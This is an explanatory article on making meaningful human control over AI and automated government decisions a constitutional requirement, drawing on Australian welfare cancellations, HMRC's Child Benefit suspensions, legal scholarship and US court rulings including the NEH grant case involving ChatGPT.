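# Human control over AI as a constitutional requirement

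## What it means to require human control in a constitution

A constitutional requirement of human control over AI is a rule in a country's highest law that forbids an AI system from taking an action that can breach a person's constitutional rights unless a human has real control over that action. Public authorities already use software to stop payments and select people for investigation, and it can be hard to name the person who decided.

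In Australia, for example, job seekers receive income support on condition that they complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so collect demerit points and eventually face cancellation of their payments, which means waiting four weeks and reapplying. Until April 2022, under the statute, the decision-maker "must" impose this penalty on anyone who had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response when a person had no excuse. Such a person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

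Nobody changed the software. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) recounts, an official who found no reasonable excuse recorded the failure in the computer system, and the system cancelled the payment at once. This happened to 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused such cancellations in July 2024. The payment usually ranges from about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight, already below the estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult. The Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful. (Cancellations of a different kind, for people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks, resumed on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR.)

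The official decided only about the excuse, and the software carried out the cancellation. In law, the decision belonged to the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, because the statute lets the Secretary use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the Secretary's own. A court can therefore attribute the decision to a person, but this does not mean that anyone considered the question Parliament had added, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials had not. The department explained that its policy staff assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while its lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment.

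Judging by the Ombudsman's description, this was conventional software that followed programmed rules, probably not what most people now mean by AI. But AI separates the person who supplies the input from the resulting action in the same way.

### What constitutional rank adds

The wrong in Australia was a breach of an ordinary statute. Parliament had introduced the requirement for human judgement by replacing one word, "must", and it could remove the requirement by changing that word back. If "must" had remained, the Ombudsman's main objection would not have applied, even though the software would have affected people in the same way.

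A constitutional requirement of human control over AI binds the legislature as well as the officials who carry out its laws. If a statute conflicts with the requirement, courts in many countries can strike the statute down or refuse to apply it. The requirement is also hard to repeal, because an ordinary majority is not enough. Amending Germany's Basic Law, for example, takes two-thirds of the votes in both legislative chambers. Müller's *Rights in the Digital Age*, a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, argues for putting digital rights into constitutions largely for these reasons, and adds that a constitution gives people the same protection in every part of a federal country.

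A constitutional right is one that binds lawmakers as well as officials and that a court can enforce against both. It may appear in a constitution or in a charter of equal rank, such as the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The rights in Britain's Human Rights Act do not meet this definition, because a court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with them but cannot set that Act aside. Australia's national constitution has no bill of rights, and nothing in it would have stopped Parliament from explicitly ordering automatic cancellation.

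Constitutional status makes a clause hard to repeal even if it is badly worded, and AI changes faster than constitutions do. Müller therefore wants constitutional frameworks that are adaptable as well as robust, but such frameworks are hard to draft.

Governments can also fail to carry out a legal duty. The same 2022 statute required the Secretary to adopt a "Digital Protections Framework" for job seekers, covering natural justice, bias and privacy, among other things. More than three years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that no framework existed. The department had drafted one but postponed it to keep it consistent with government-wide work on automated decisions. A constitutional duty could likewise go unfulfilled if nobody had standing to enforce it in court.

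### Whom constitutional rights bind

Constitutional rights mainly bind the state. A pensioner may have a constitutional complaint if a ministry's software stops her pension, but if a bank's software closes her account, she usually has to rely on contract, consumer or data protection law.

Some legal systems also apply constitutional rights between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal application. South Africa's constitution, for example, binds private persons and companies as far as the nature of the right allows. Müller argues for horizontal application where technology companies hold powers that resemble those of a state, for instance through their control of critical infrastructure. A country that rejects it can still regulate companies by ordinary statute, but the legislature can change such a statute as easily as any other.

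The line between state and company is also less clear than the doctrine suggests. In the Australian scheme, outsourced employment services providers set the tasks for most job seekers, and at some stages the provider decides whether a person had a valid reason for missing one. If a clause covered only "public authorities", whether it applied to these firms would be open to dispute.

### The basic terms

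The terms below describe what a system does and where a person stands in relation to it.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous action | A step with effects outside the AI system that the system takes without a human deciding on that particular step | A bank's fraud software blocks a customer's card at the supermarket till |
| Rights-affecting action | An action of a kind that can limit a constitutional right, whether or not it turns out to be unlawful | The police search the messages on someone's phone, with a valid warrant or without one |
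| Human oversight | The wider legal term for arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system | A school lets software mark essays, while a teacher checks samples and can switch it off |
| Human-in-the-loop | An arrangement in which no action takes effect until a person has approved it | A dispensing machine releases a repeat prescription only after the pharmacist approves it |
| Human-on-the-loop | An arrangement in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in | A car keeps to its lane while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel |
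| Review after the fact | Reconsideration by a person once the action has taken effect, usually because the person affected asks for it | A video platform's software removes a clip, and an employee looks at it again after a complaint |

The constitutional rule applies to actions that are both autonomous and affect rights. It doesn't cover software that reroutes a delivery van, which leaves rights unaffected, or decisions about rights that people make without a machine. The Australian cancellations show how easy it is to misclassify an action. An official sat at a keyboard immediately before each one, so there appeared to be a human in the loop. But the cancellations were autonomous, because the official decided only the finding about the excuse and no person approved the cancellation itself.

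The mere presence of a human is therefore a poor test of control. EU law requires human involvement in many places, but *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), an essay on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, warns that much of it may be symbolic. EU platform law, for example, lets software take down content and requires qualified staff only to handle complaints, when the harm may already have happened. The standard a constitutional rule needs is meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. It means control by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to change what the system does, and who answers for the result.

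### A right, a duty and a ban

People who call for human control may be asking for quite different things.

One way a constitution can require human control is to give people affected by a decision the right to have a human make it, which they can invoke or leave unused. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, though with large exceptions. A decision is solely automated if no human is involved in a way the law counts as real.

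Requiring human control can also mean that the state has a duty to keep control of its AI systems. The duty applies whether or not anybody complains, and it concerns each system as a whole, including who may alter it, who tests it and who can stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, but it covers private systems as well as state ones.

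A ban on certain automated acts is different again. The legislature decides that a machine should not do a thing, or that nobody should do it with a machine, and good supervision is no defence. Article 5 of the AI Act contains a list of such prohibitions. (All of these provisions are ordinary EU legislation and rank below the Charter.)

A British case shows how much the three can differ. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit. In August 2025, after a pilot the year before, it began to roll out a scheme that compared its list of claimants with Home Office travel data to find people who had moved abroad. In this first rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the United Kingdom. The travel data was known to include intended departures as well as real ones, and to miss people who came home by another route.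 The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother who flew to Italy from Belfast and returned through Dublin. The Irish land border has no passport checks, so the Home Office had no record of her return.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 about 14,400 of some 23,700 closed cases had turned out to be eligible. In Northern Ireland the figure was 744 out of 826. HMRC later accepted confirmation by telephone, which probably made eligibility easier to show and may explain some of the overall share, but it can hardly explain the Northern Irish figure.

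According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC said that it had used no automated decision-making and that its staff had suspended the payments manually, following guidance. If that is right, a person made the decision in every claimant's case, so a ban on automated suspensions would not have affected the scheme.

The scheme failed the duty of control, because people made thousands of decisions within a process that nobody properly controlled. During the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs of continuing employment in payroll records, and this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone's payment stopped. For the rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The rollout also used five years of travel data instead of the pilot's twelve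 months, a change that nobody had planned and that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The National Audit Office reports that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

The opposite can happen as well. An agency could meet the duty by testing its software thoroughly, watching its error rate and being able to stop it within minutes, yet still deny the right by never giving any claimant a human decision.

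The constitutional rule defined at the outset bans AI systems from taking actions that affect people's rights unless there is real human control. To meet this condition, an authority has to do most of what the duty demands. Whether the person affected also gets a right she can enforce in court depends on how the clause is worded, so drafters should not assume that the ban alone creates one.

### The other kind of constitution

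In AI, the word "constitution" has a second meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a document called *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models and explains that the text plays a central part in training them. The document takes precedence over the company's other guidance for the model, which is perhaps the closest it comes to a constitution in the legal sense. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

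Anthropic's constitution is a training document. No legislature or people adopted it, a person affected by an AI's action cannot enforce it in court, and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. Askell and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They do not intend it as a rigid legal document, and they expect to revise it. They also concede that the model may not always behave as the document describes, and they exempt some specialised models from it.

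The legal scholar Shany, in *In Claude We Trust?*, notes that the 2026 text never mentions human rights by name, whereas the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He wants the text to include human rights, and thinks this would protect people better than terms negotiated between an AI company and a defence ministry. That may well be true, but training a model to respect rights builds a safeguard into the product without settling who is accountable when the product fails.

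Anyone who drafts or applies a legal constitution faces questions in a rough order, because each answer narrows the next. The first is whether a given right requires a human at all or only a sound decision. Existing court rulings, first on fair procedure, equality and free speech and then on privacy and data protection, show how much a new clause would add. The drafter must then decide which automated actions the rule covers and whether a person must act before, during or after them. Next come the legal test for meaningful control and measurements of whether reviewers actually stop wrongful actions. Engineers can then use both to build the limits into systems that act on their own. The wording of the clause follows, with texts from Switzerland and Greece to compare, and enforcement comes last.

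## Deciding whether a right calls for a human or only for a sound decision

There are two different reasons to put a human into an automated decision about someone's rights. The state may owe the person affected a human decision, whatever the result, or people may, for now, be better than software at avoiding certain mistakes.

If human involvement is required only to reduce errors, the requirement should lapse once software makes fewer errors alone than with a human, because it would then do harm. If the state owes people a human decision, the requirement should remain however good the software becomes. EU law has mostly not settled which of these reasons applies. The essay on Verfassungsblog that warned of symbolic humans also raises the question of whether the benchmark for human involvement is the error rate or something else. It cautions that unexamined trust in humans may entrench bad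 practices just because people carry them out.

Sometimes accuracy is all that matters. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts the episode as one sign of public unease about machines. Nobody has a right to have a human choose where the city digs. The residents' interest was in safe water, and the human decisions served it worse. It is less obvious whether accuracy is enough when the decision is about a person.

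### The case for a human as such

The argument from dignity usually starts from the Kantian claim that the state may not treat a person merely as a means. It holds that software comes close to doing this because it reduces someone to a set of recorded traits and treats her like anyone else with the same traits, while only another person can see what is particular about her. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give the argument a practical form. They say automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data and leave out the rest, which they think changes the nature of the decision itself.

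Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, distrusts the word "dignity", which has five different meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone, according to one survey. He also argues that an official with a long queue may assess a claimant in minutes, dwell on her failings and perhaps come to dislike her. People who already feel a stigma about claiming benefits may well prefer a machine that doesn't judge them. This is a good reason to let people choose the machine, but not to deny a human to those who want one.

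Huq takes one version of the data-point argument more seriously, and explains it with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is in another room, and a friend who looks at the screen both believe that it is blue. Both have good grounds, but if the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue. When software infers fraud from how often similar people commit it, the inference is like the owner's belief, since the software would have flagged this claimant even if she were honest. Huq accepts that the difference matters when the state assigns blame, and that penalties based on such evidence deter nobody, because honest behaviour doesn't help anyone avoid them. He denies that the argument supports a general right to a human, because most government tools predict the future and an authority can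 feed individual evidence to a machine. He seems right about that, since a human who penalised people on the same statistics would wrong them in the same way. The argument therefore supports a rule about evidence.

The next argument does depend on who decides. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the claim that humans catch what machines miss to "wear thin" as technology improves, so they base the case for human judgment on democratic equality instead. They argue that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, so that the two roles could always be reversed. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be the defendant. Software cannot be a defendant, however good its verdicts are, so on this view the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

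Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is only a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. A legislature might secure restraint in punishment, for example, by capping the sentences that the software can impose. Another difficulty is that many officials already make decisions that could never be applied to them. A citizen who orders a deportation cannot be deported. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that this is a defect in deportation law, but then their argument also counts against much existing human administration. The argument fits juries, their main example, much better than it fits benefits offices.

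In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role reversal with mercy. They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one, and asking is pointless unless someone has the power to grant it.

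Mercy is an exception to a rule that works as intended, but sometimes the rule, or the data behind it, is flawed. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Out of a similar concern, Chaudhary (2026), in *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance*, calls for a right to human decision-making in India and connects it with the constitution's protections of equality (Article 14) and of life and personal liberty (Article 21). He begins with Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old who starved to death in Jharkhand in 2017 after the authorities cancelled her family's ration card because they could not link it to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system.

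A human decision might not have saved her. An official with orders to cancel every unlinked card would have cancelled this one too. A rule that nobody loses food because their card is unlinked would have protected the family with no human involved. The case supports requiring a human decision only if the human may depart from the rule, and it supports a safer default at least as strongly.

The remaining argument for requiring a human is answerability. A person whose benefit stops can ask an official why, and if the reason is a bad one, the official or the minister can take the blame. Software can print a reason, but it can't take the blame for a bad one. Huq replies that the law tolerates a great deal of unexplained power. The US Supreme Court, for instance, typically turns away appeals without giving reasons. He adds that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier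 when they chose the data and the goal.

Reasons supplied in advance can go out of date, as they did in the Australian software once Parliament had amended the statute. Having a human involved in every decision doesn't guarantee answerability either. HMRC says staff were involved in operating its Child Benefit scheme, but no single senior official was in charge. Answerability seems to require a named official with power over the system, and records good enough to explain a particular result. That official probably doesn't need to make most decisions personally.

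### The case for a better machine

Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" to describe a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that the predicted event happens to about 30% of the people given a 30% risk. He calls the idea tentative and admits that someone still has to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of an algorithm.

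His starting point is that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the tasks both can do. He cites a study of arraignments for domestic violence, the hearings at which a judge decides whether to release an accused person. According to the study, the share of released defendants who offend again could fall from 20% to 10% if a machine made the choice. (Huq notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular individual.)

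Huq objects that letting people appeal a machine's decisions to a human may create more errors than it removes. Suppose a tool refuses 1,000 applications for housing, 50 of them wrongly, and makes no other mistakes. Two hundred of the refused applicants appeal, of whom 30 deserve housing and 170 do not. The human reviewers correct 24 of the 30 wrongful refusals, but they also grant housing to 34 of the 170 who do not deserve it. The appeals raise the number of errors from 50 to 60, because 26 wrongful refusals remain and there are now 34 wrongful grants.

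Appeals may also come from the wrong people. In a later *Psyche* essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades. His real example is American sentencing. After federal judges gained more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and the judges as the human addition. He concedes that differences between judges are not errors in themselves, though some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. People who review software's decisions may do no better, and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticises governments for relying on them.

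But the total of 60 gives every error the same weight, which is strange when a constitutional right is at stake. If people have a constitutional right to housing, the appeals reduced the possible breaches of that right from 50 to 26. Wrongful grants cost public money and, as Huq rightly points out, may take a home from someone in greater need. Still, a legislature can pay for more homes, whereas a person wrongly turned away has lost what the constitution promised her. This argument is weaker for bail, where a mistaken release may lead to a violent crime against someone else.

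Huq also thinks that correcting individual cases can delay repairing the whole system. If the software lacks a relevant fact about Taylor, the agency should improve the data, and audits find such faults better than scattered complaints do. Better data would help the next applicant, but Taylor needs somewhere to live now. An agency can surely correct Taylor's case and improve its data, although it has to pay for both out of one budget.

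The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq, draws a bolder conclusion from the same premise, suggesting that public preferences for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions made by AI. Wolswinkel (2024), in *Good administration in a digital environment*, considers how a constitution could include such a demand. His essay, part of a collection that grew out of an invitation from the Dutch interior ministry, proposes two clauses for the Dutch constitution, neither of which mentions algorithms. One would oblige the authorities to "protect and improve" the digital environment, much as they must already look after the physical one. The other would give everyone the right to have government bodies handle their affairs impartially, fairly, transparently and within a reasonable time.

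Wolswinkel argues that the clauses together could even imply a right to algorithmic decision-making, though he says only that this cannot be ruled out. If an office takes two years over a permit that software could issue fairly in a day, the applicant might have a constitutional complaint that the office did not use software. The inference has gaps. A court that finds the delay unlawful can let the authority choose between software and more staff, and a duty to improve the digital environment leaves plenty of room for that choice. Transparency may also count against the software, and by Wolswinkel's own account it is the principle that has driven Dutch case law on algorithmic decisions so far.

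### Fair procedure as a middle position

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) fits neither camp. Citron, an American legal scholar, wrote it after programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which in effect changed the law without a vote or public consultation. Her remedies are mainly procedural. She proposes that software keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that an agency can explain a refusal to the claimant. Agencies should also test their systems and open the code to outside scrutiny. Officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and should explain how much they relied on the computer.

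This scheme involves humans throughout because a fair procedure needs them. Citron would also keep software away from decisions that call for discretion, because programmers who turn a flexible standard into fixed code are making policy. The scheme would have helped Taylor, who needed to know what the background check had found and to reach someone who could correct it.

The middle position does not settle whether software could one day hold the hearing. Huq thinks due process may not always require a human, but he says it is arguably difficult to make sense of a hearing unless a person listens or reads the submissions. If he is right, fair procedure does require a human, at least for anyone who contests a decision. But if a hearing only serves to bring relevant facts into the decision, a good enough machine could conduct it.

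### A tax bill and a child taken into care

Suppose a country taxes income above 10,000 at 20%. A woman who earned 40,000 owes 6,000, and a human who checks that figure can only confirm it or get it wrong. Huq's point about closed rules applies here. When the law fixes in advance which facts count, a person who hears other facts cannot use them. The dignity argument also has little force, since it is hard to see how this calculation could insult anyone.

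The assessment will be wrong, however, if its inputs are wrong. She might say that 5,000 of the 40,000 was a tax-free gift from her brother. If that is true, she owes 5,000, but someone has to decide whether to believe her. If she paid late because she was in hospital, the tax office may have power to waive the penalty, and that decision calls for discretion and perhaps mercy. So even a tax system that calculates every bill automatically needs people for the disputes and the exceptions, though perhaps not permanently. Huq would let software take over the factual disputes once it resolved them more accurately than people did. Citron's position would allow that only if the taxpayer still got a fair hearing.

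A decision to remove a child from her parents is very different. The authority has to establish what happened, predict what may happen, and weigh the danger at home against the harm of separation. Software could help with the prediction, and some agencies already use risk scores for child abuse. Huq mentions a public worry that these scores ignore a parent's efforts to improve her life. The records are also incomplete, because they show which children came to harm after staying at home but not what would have happened to the removed children if they had stayed. Above all, no record contains the right answer about how much risk justifies breaking up a family, so it isn't clear what an accurate decision would be.

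Huq favors a human decision-maker here. He holds that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component or be used where there is no measurable outcome to predict. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also favor a human, but for the parents' sake, because a judge can imagine losing her own child.

The agreement may not last, though, because Huq's limit depends on what machines can do and the argument from role reversal does not. Huq presents his limit as a technical one that holds "at least until it is possible to settle morals by machine". He saw no prospect of that in 2020, when he was writing about tools that sort and score. Language models now discuss moral choices fluently. That is different from making them well, but a drafter who relies on a technical limit should expect people to claim that technology has passed it.

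The need for a human depends on how much the law leaves to judgement, so family life does not always call for one and property sometimes does. A court can use software to calculate child maintenance from a fixed formula, but a tax office needs judgement to decide whether a scheme is a sham. The Australian change from "must" to "may" turned a fixed rule into a question of judgement.

### What each position means for the wording

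A drafter who wants a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy should leave accuracy out of the clause. A clause such as "Only a human being may decide to separate a child from her parents" stays in force however much software improves, unless it is amended. The reason for requiring a human still affects the details. If the reason is dignity, the person affected should be free to waive the requirement and let a machine decide. If it is role reversal, one person's waiver may not be enough, because role reversal concerns equality among citizens. A clause based on mercy must give the official power to depart from the rule, and one based on answerability must require a record of who made the decision.

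Someone who sides with Huq would write about the decision instead: "Everyone has the right to an accurate and unbiased decision." The legislature could then require human control as a means to that end for as long as it helps, but it is difficult to establish when it has stopped helping. An authority that saves money by removing its reviewers should not certify that they are unnecessary. Whoever certifies this should count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful grants, as the housing example shows. Otherwise the protection could lapse while it was still preventing breaches.

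Citron's position leads to a clause that guarantees reasons, a record and a hearing but does not specify who must make the original decision. Wolswinkel's right to good administration is broader still and will not become outdated as technology changes, but it leaves the courts to decide whether a given case needs a human, and they may eventually decide that it needs an algorithm instead.

A rule that bans autonomous actions that affect rights unless a human has meaningful control belongs with the first group, because it makes no exception for accurate software. A drafter who agrees with Huq about tax bills could keep the ban and let the legislature exempt decisions where the law fixes every relevant fact in advance. The exemption should end as soon as the person affected disputes one of those facts.

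## What courts require under fair procedure, equality and free speech

In the rulings below, American and South African judges applied older guarantees of fair procedure, equal treatment, free speech and social security rather than any constitutional clause about machines. The earliest ruling dates from a time when caseworkers made such decisions themselves. The rulings matter to a drafter because a new clause only has to cover what these guarantees leave out.

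### A hearing before the money stops

The US Constitution bars the federal government and the states from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court accepted that this protection covers welfare payments, because a person who meets the statute's conditions is entitled to them.

The case came from New York City. A caseworker who thought a family no longer qualified took the matter to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the family received a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official in writing to review the file. The family could appear in person at a hearing only after the payments had stopped.

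The Court held that the hearing had to take place before payments stopped. People on welfare usually have nothing else to live on, so an eligible family that loses its payments by mistake may go hungry while it waits for a hearing. The authority must give notice and reasons, let the recipient speak and question the witnesses against her, and leave the decision to someone impartial who took no part in the original one. That person must explain the decision and rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. Written replies were not enough, partly because someone who writes a letter cannot see which points trouble the decision-maker and so cannot adapt her argument.

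Under this ruling, an automated system may not stop subsistence payments before the recipient has had a hearing. The ruling also comes close to a right to be heard by a human, since the procedure assumes that somebody is listening. But the Court had no reason in 1970 to consider anything else, and some future government will presumably argue that a language model can listen and adapt too. The Court also left open what due process requires when nobody disputes the facts. For example, an oral hearing may be unnecessary if a payment ends on a child's eighteenth birthday and everyone agrees on the date.

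### Putting a value on each safeguard

Six years later the Court limited *Goldberg*. George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that his disability had ended. The agency told him why and let him reply in writing, but he could have a hearing only after the payments stopped, and a final decision typically took more than a year. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that this procedure was enough. It reasoned that disability benefits are not based on financial need, and that medical reports are usually more reliable than the evidence in welfare cases, which often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

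To reach this result the Court weighed three factors, which American judges still use:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost in money and administration.

HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit provides real figures for working through this test, although British courts do not use it. Suppose an American state had suspended payments in the same way to families entitled to them by statute.

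The private interest would be serious, though usually less so than in *Goldberg*, because Child Benefit also goes to families who are not poor. (For the Australian job seekers, whose payment was already below the poverty line, it would be about as serious as in *Goldberg*.)

The second factor is the risk of error. In Eldridge's case the parties disagreed on how to measure it. The reversal rate was 58.6% among the reconsidered decisions that people appealed but 3.3% overall, and the Court gave such statistics little weight. HMRC's figure is harder to dismiss because it covers nearly everyone whose payment stopped. In about 14,400 of some 23,700 closed cases, or 61%, the recipient turned out to be eligible. Even if confirming eligibility by telephone inflated this share somewhat, the risk of error was very high.

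A court would then estimate what extra safeguards could have achieved. In the pilot, the payroll check that HMRC later moved to the end of the process had removed 12% of the matches. At that rate, it would have spared about 2,900 of the 23,794 claimants. Writing to people before suspending their payments would probably have helped many more, since a large share of the eligible families could have answered in time.

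For the government, the payroll check requires experienced staff. Sending a letter costs little, but while the state waits for replies, it also keeps paying the roughly 9,300 people whose cases closed without a finding that they were eligible. An American court would very likely require the letter and might require the payroll check, but it probably wouldn't require an oral hearing for every family before the suspension.

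This calculation treats a human reviewer as one more safeguard, whose value depends on how many wrongful stops she prevents, and gives no weight to her being human. The test is more favourable to reviewers than Huq's housing example, which gave every error the same weight. If the applicants had a protected right to housing, the 24 refusals that reviewers corrected would count under the second factor, while their 34 wrongful grants would count only as a burden on the government under the third. But if software read people's replies more accurately than staff did, the same test would favour the software.

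### Scores that people could not check

A hearing is of little use to someone who cannot find out how a computer reached its result. American courts ruled differently in two cases about secret formulas.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned this rating when he refused probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

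Loomis argued that the sentence violated due process because the company kept its formula secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the tool describes groups of offenders instead of individuals and takes sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, pointing out that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records that went into the score.

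But the court also limited how judges may use the score in future cases. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must include a warning that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders. The court did not decide whether the use of sex violated equal protection, because Loomis had not made that claim. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

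This comes closer to requiring a human decision than anything else in these American rulings, because the judge must have reasons that would justify the sentence without the score. But a judge influenced by the score can nearly always find such reasons in the crime or the defendant's record. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which may be true but which nobody could check.

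In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), secrecy caused the school district more trouble. The district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept the formula secret, and even the district could not verify the scores. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' scores.

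A federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores threatening their jobs were correct. He rejected their equal protection claim because the district needed only a rational connection between the scores and its goal of better teaching. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. As a result, no court decided whether the due process claim should succeed, or whether a district may dismiss a teacher because of a score she can check.

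People carried out Houston's dismissal procedure, but they knew as little about the calculation as the teachers did. Adding another official would not have helped unless that official could recompute the score. (Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which also led to due process claims, is more important for remedies and belongs with enforcement.)

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded. The NEH is a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history and literature. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled the cancellations unlawful.

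In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, took over the process of cancelling grants. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. NEH staff had already rated the grants by hand for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president wanted agencies to stop funding. One of the two men, Justin Fox, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had considered unconnected.

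Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets from which DOGE drew up the final list. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government ended solely because this process had linked them to DEI.

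She found three violations. DOGE had no statutory power over the grants. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because a government that funds private expression may not withdraw the money over the speaker's viewpoint or a perceived association with the previous administration. They also violated equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Besides using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "Tribal" and "Gay".

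The government argued that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and noting that DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. In her discussion of equal protection, she stated a general rule that if an authority bases an official decision on categories produced by an AI system, the Constitution treats them as "the Government's own". She added that there was no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer.

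### Whether the ruling sets a standard of human oversight

Commentary has emphasized the AI. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's note, has a section on the court's criticism of AI. Another firm's note, LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), mentions AI-generated screening in its full title. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* suggests that the remark about the devil could well become a precedent in other AI cases. One could conclude that American authorities must now give AI output a meaningful human review, and McMahon's complaint about the missing review seems to support this.

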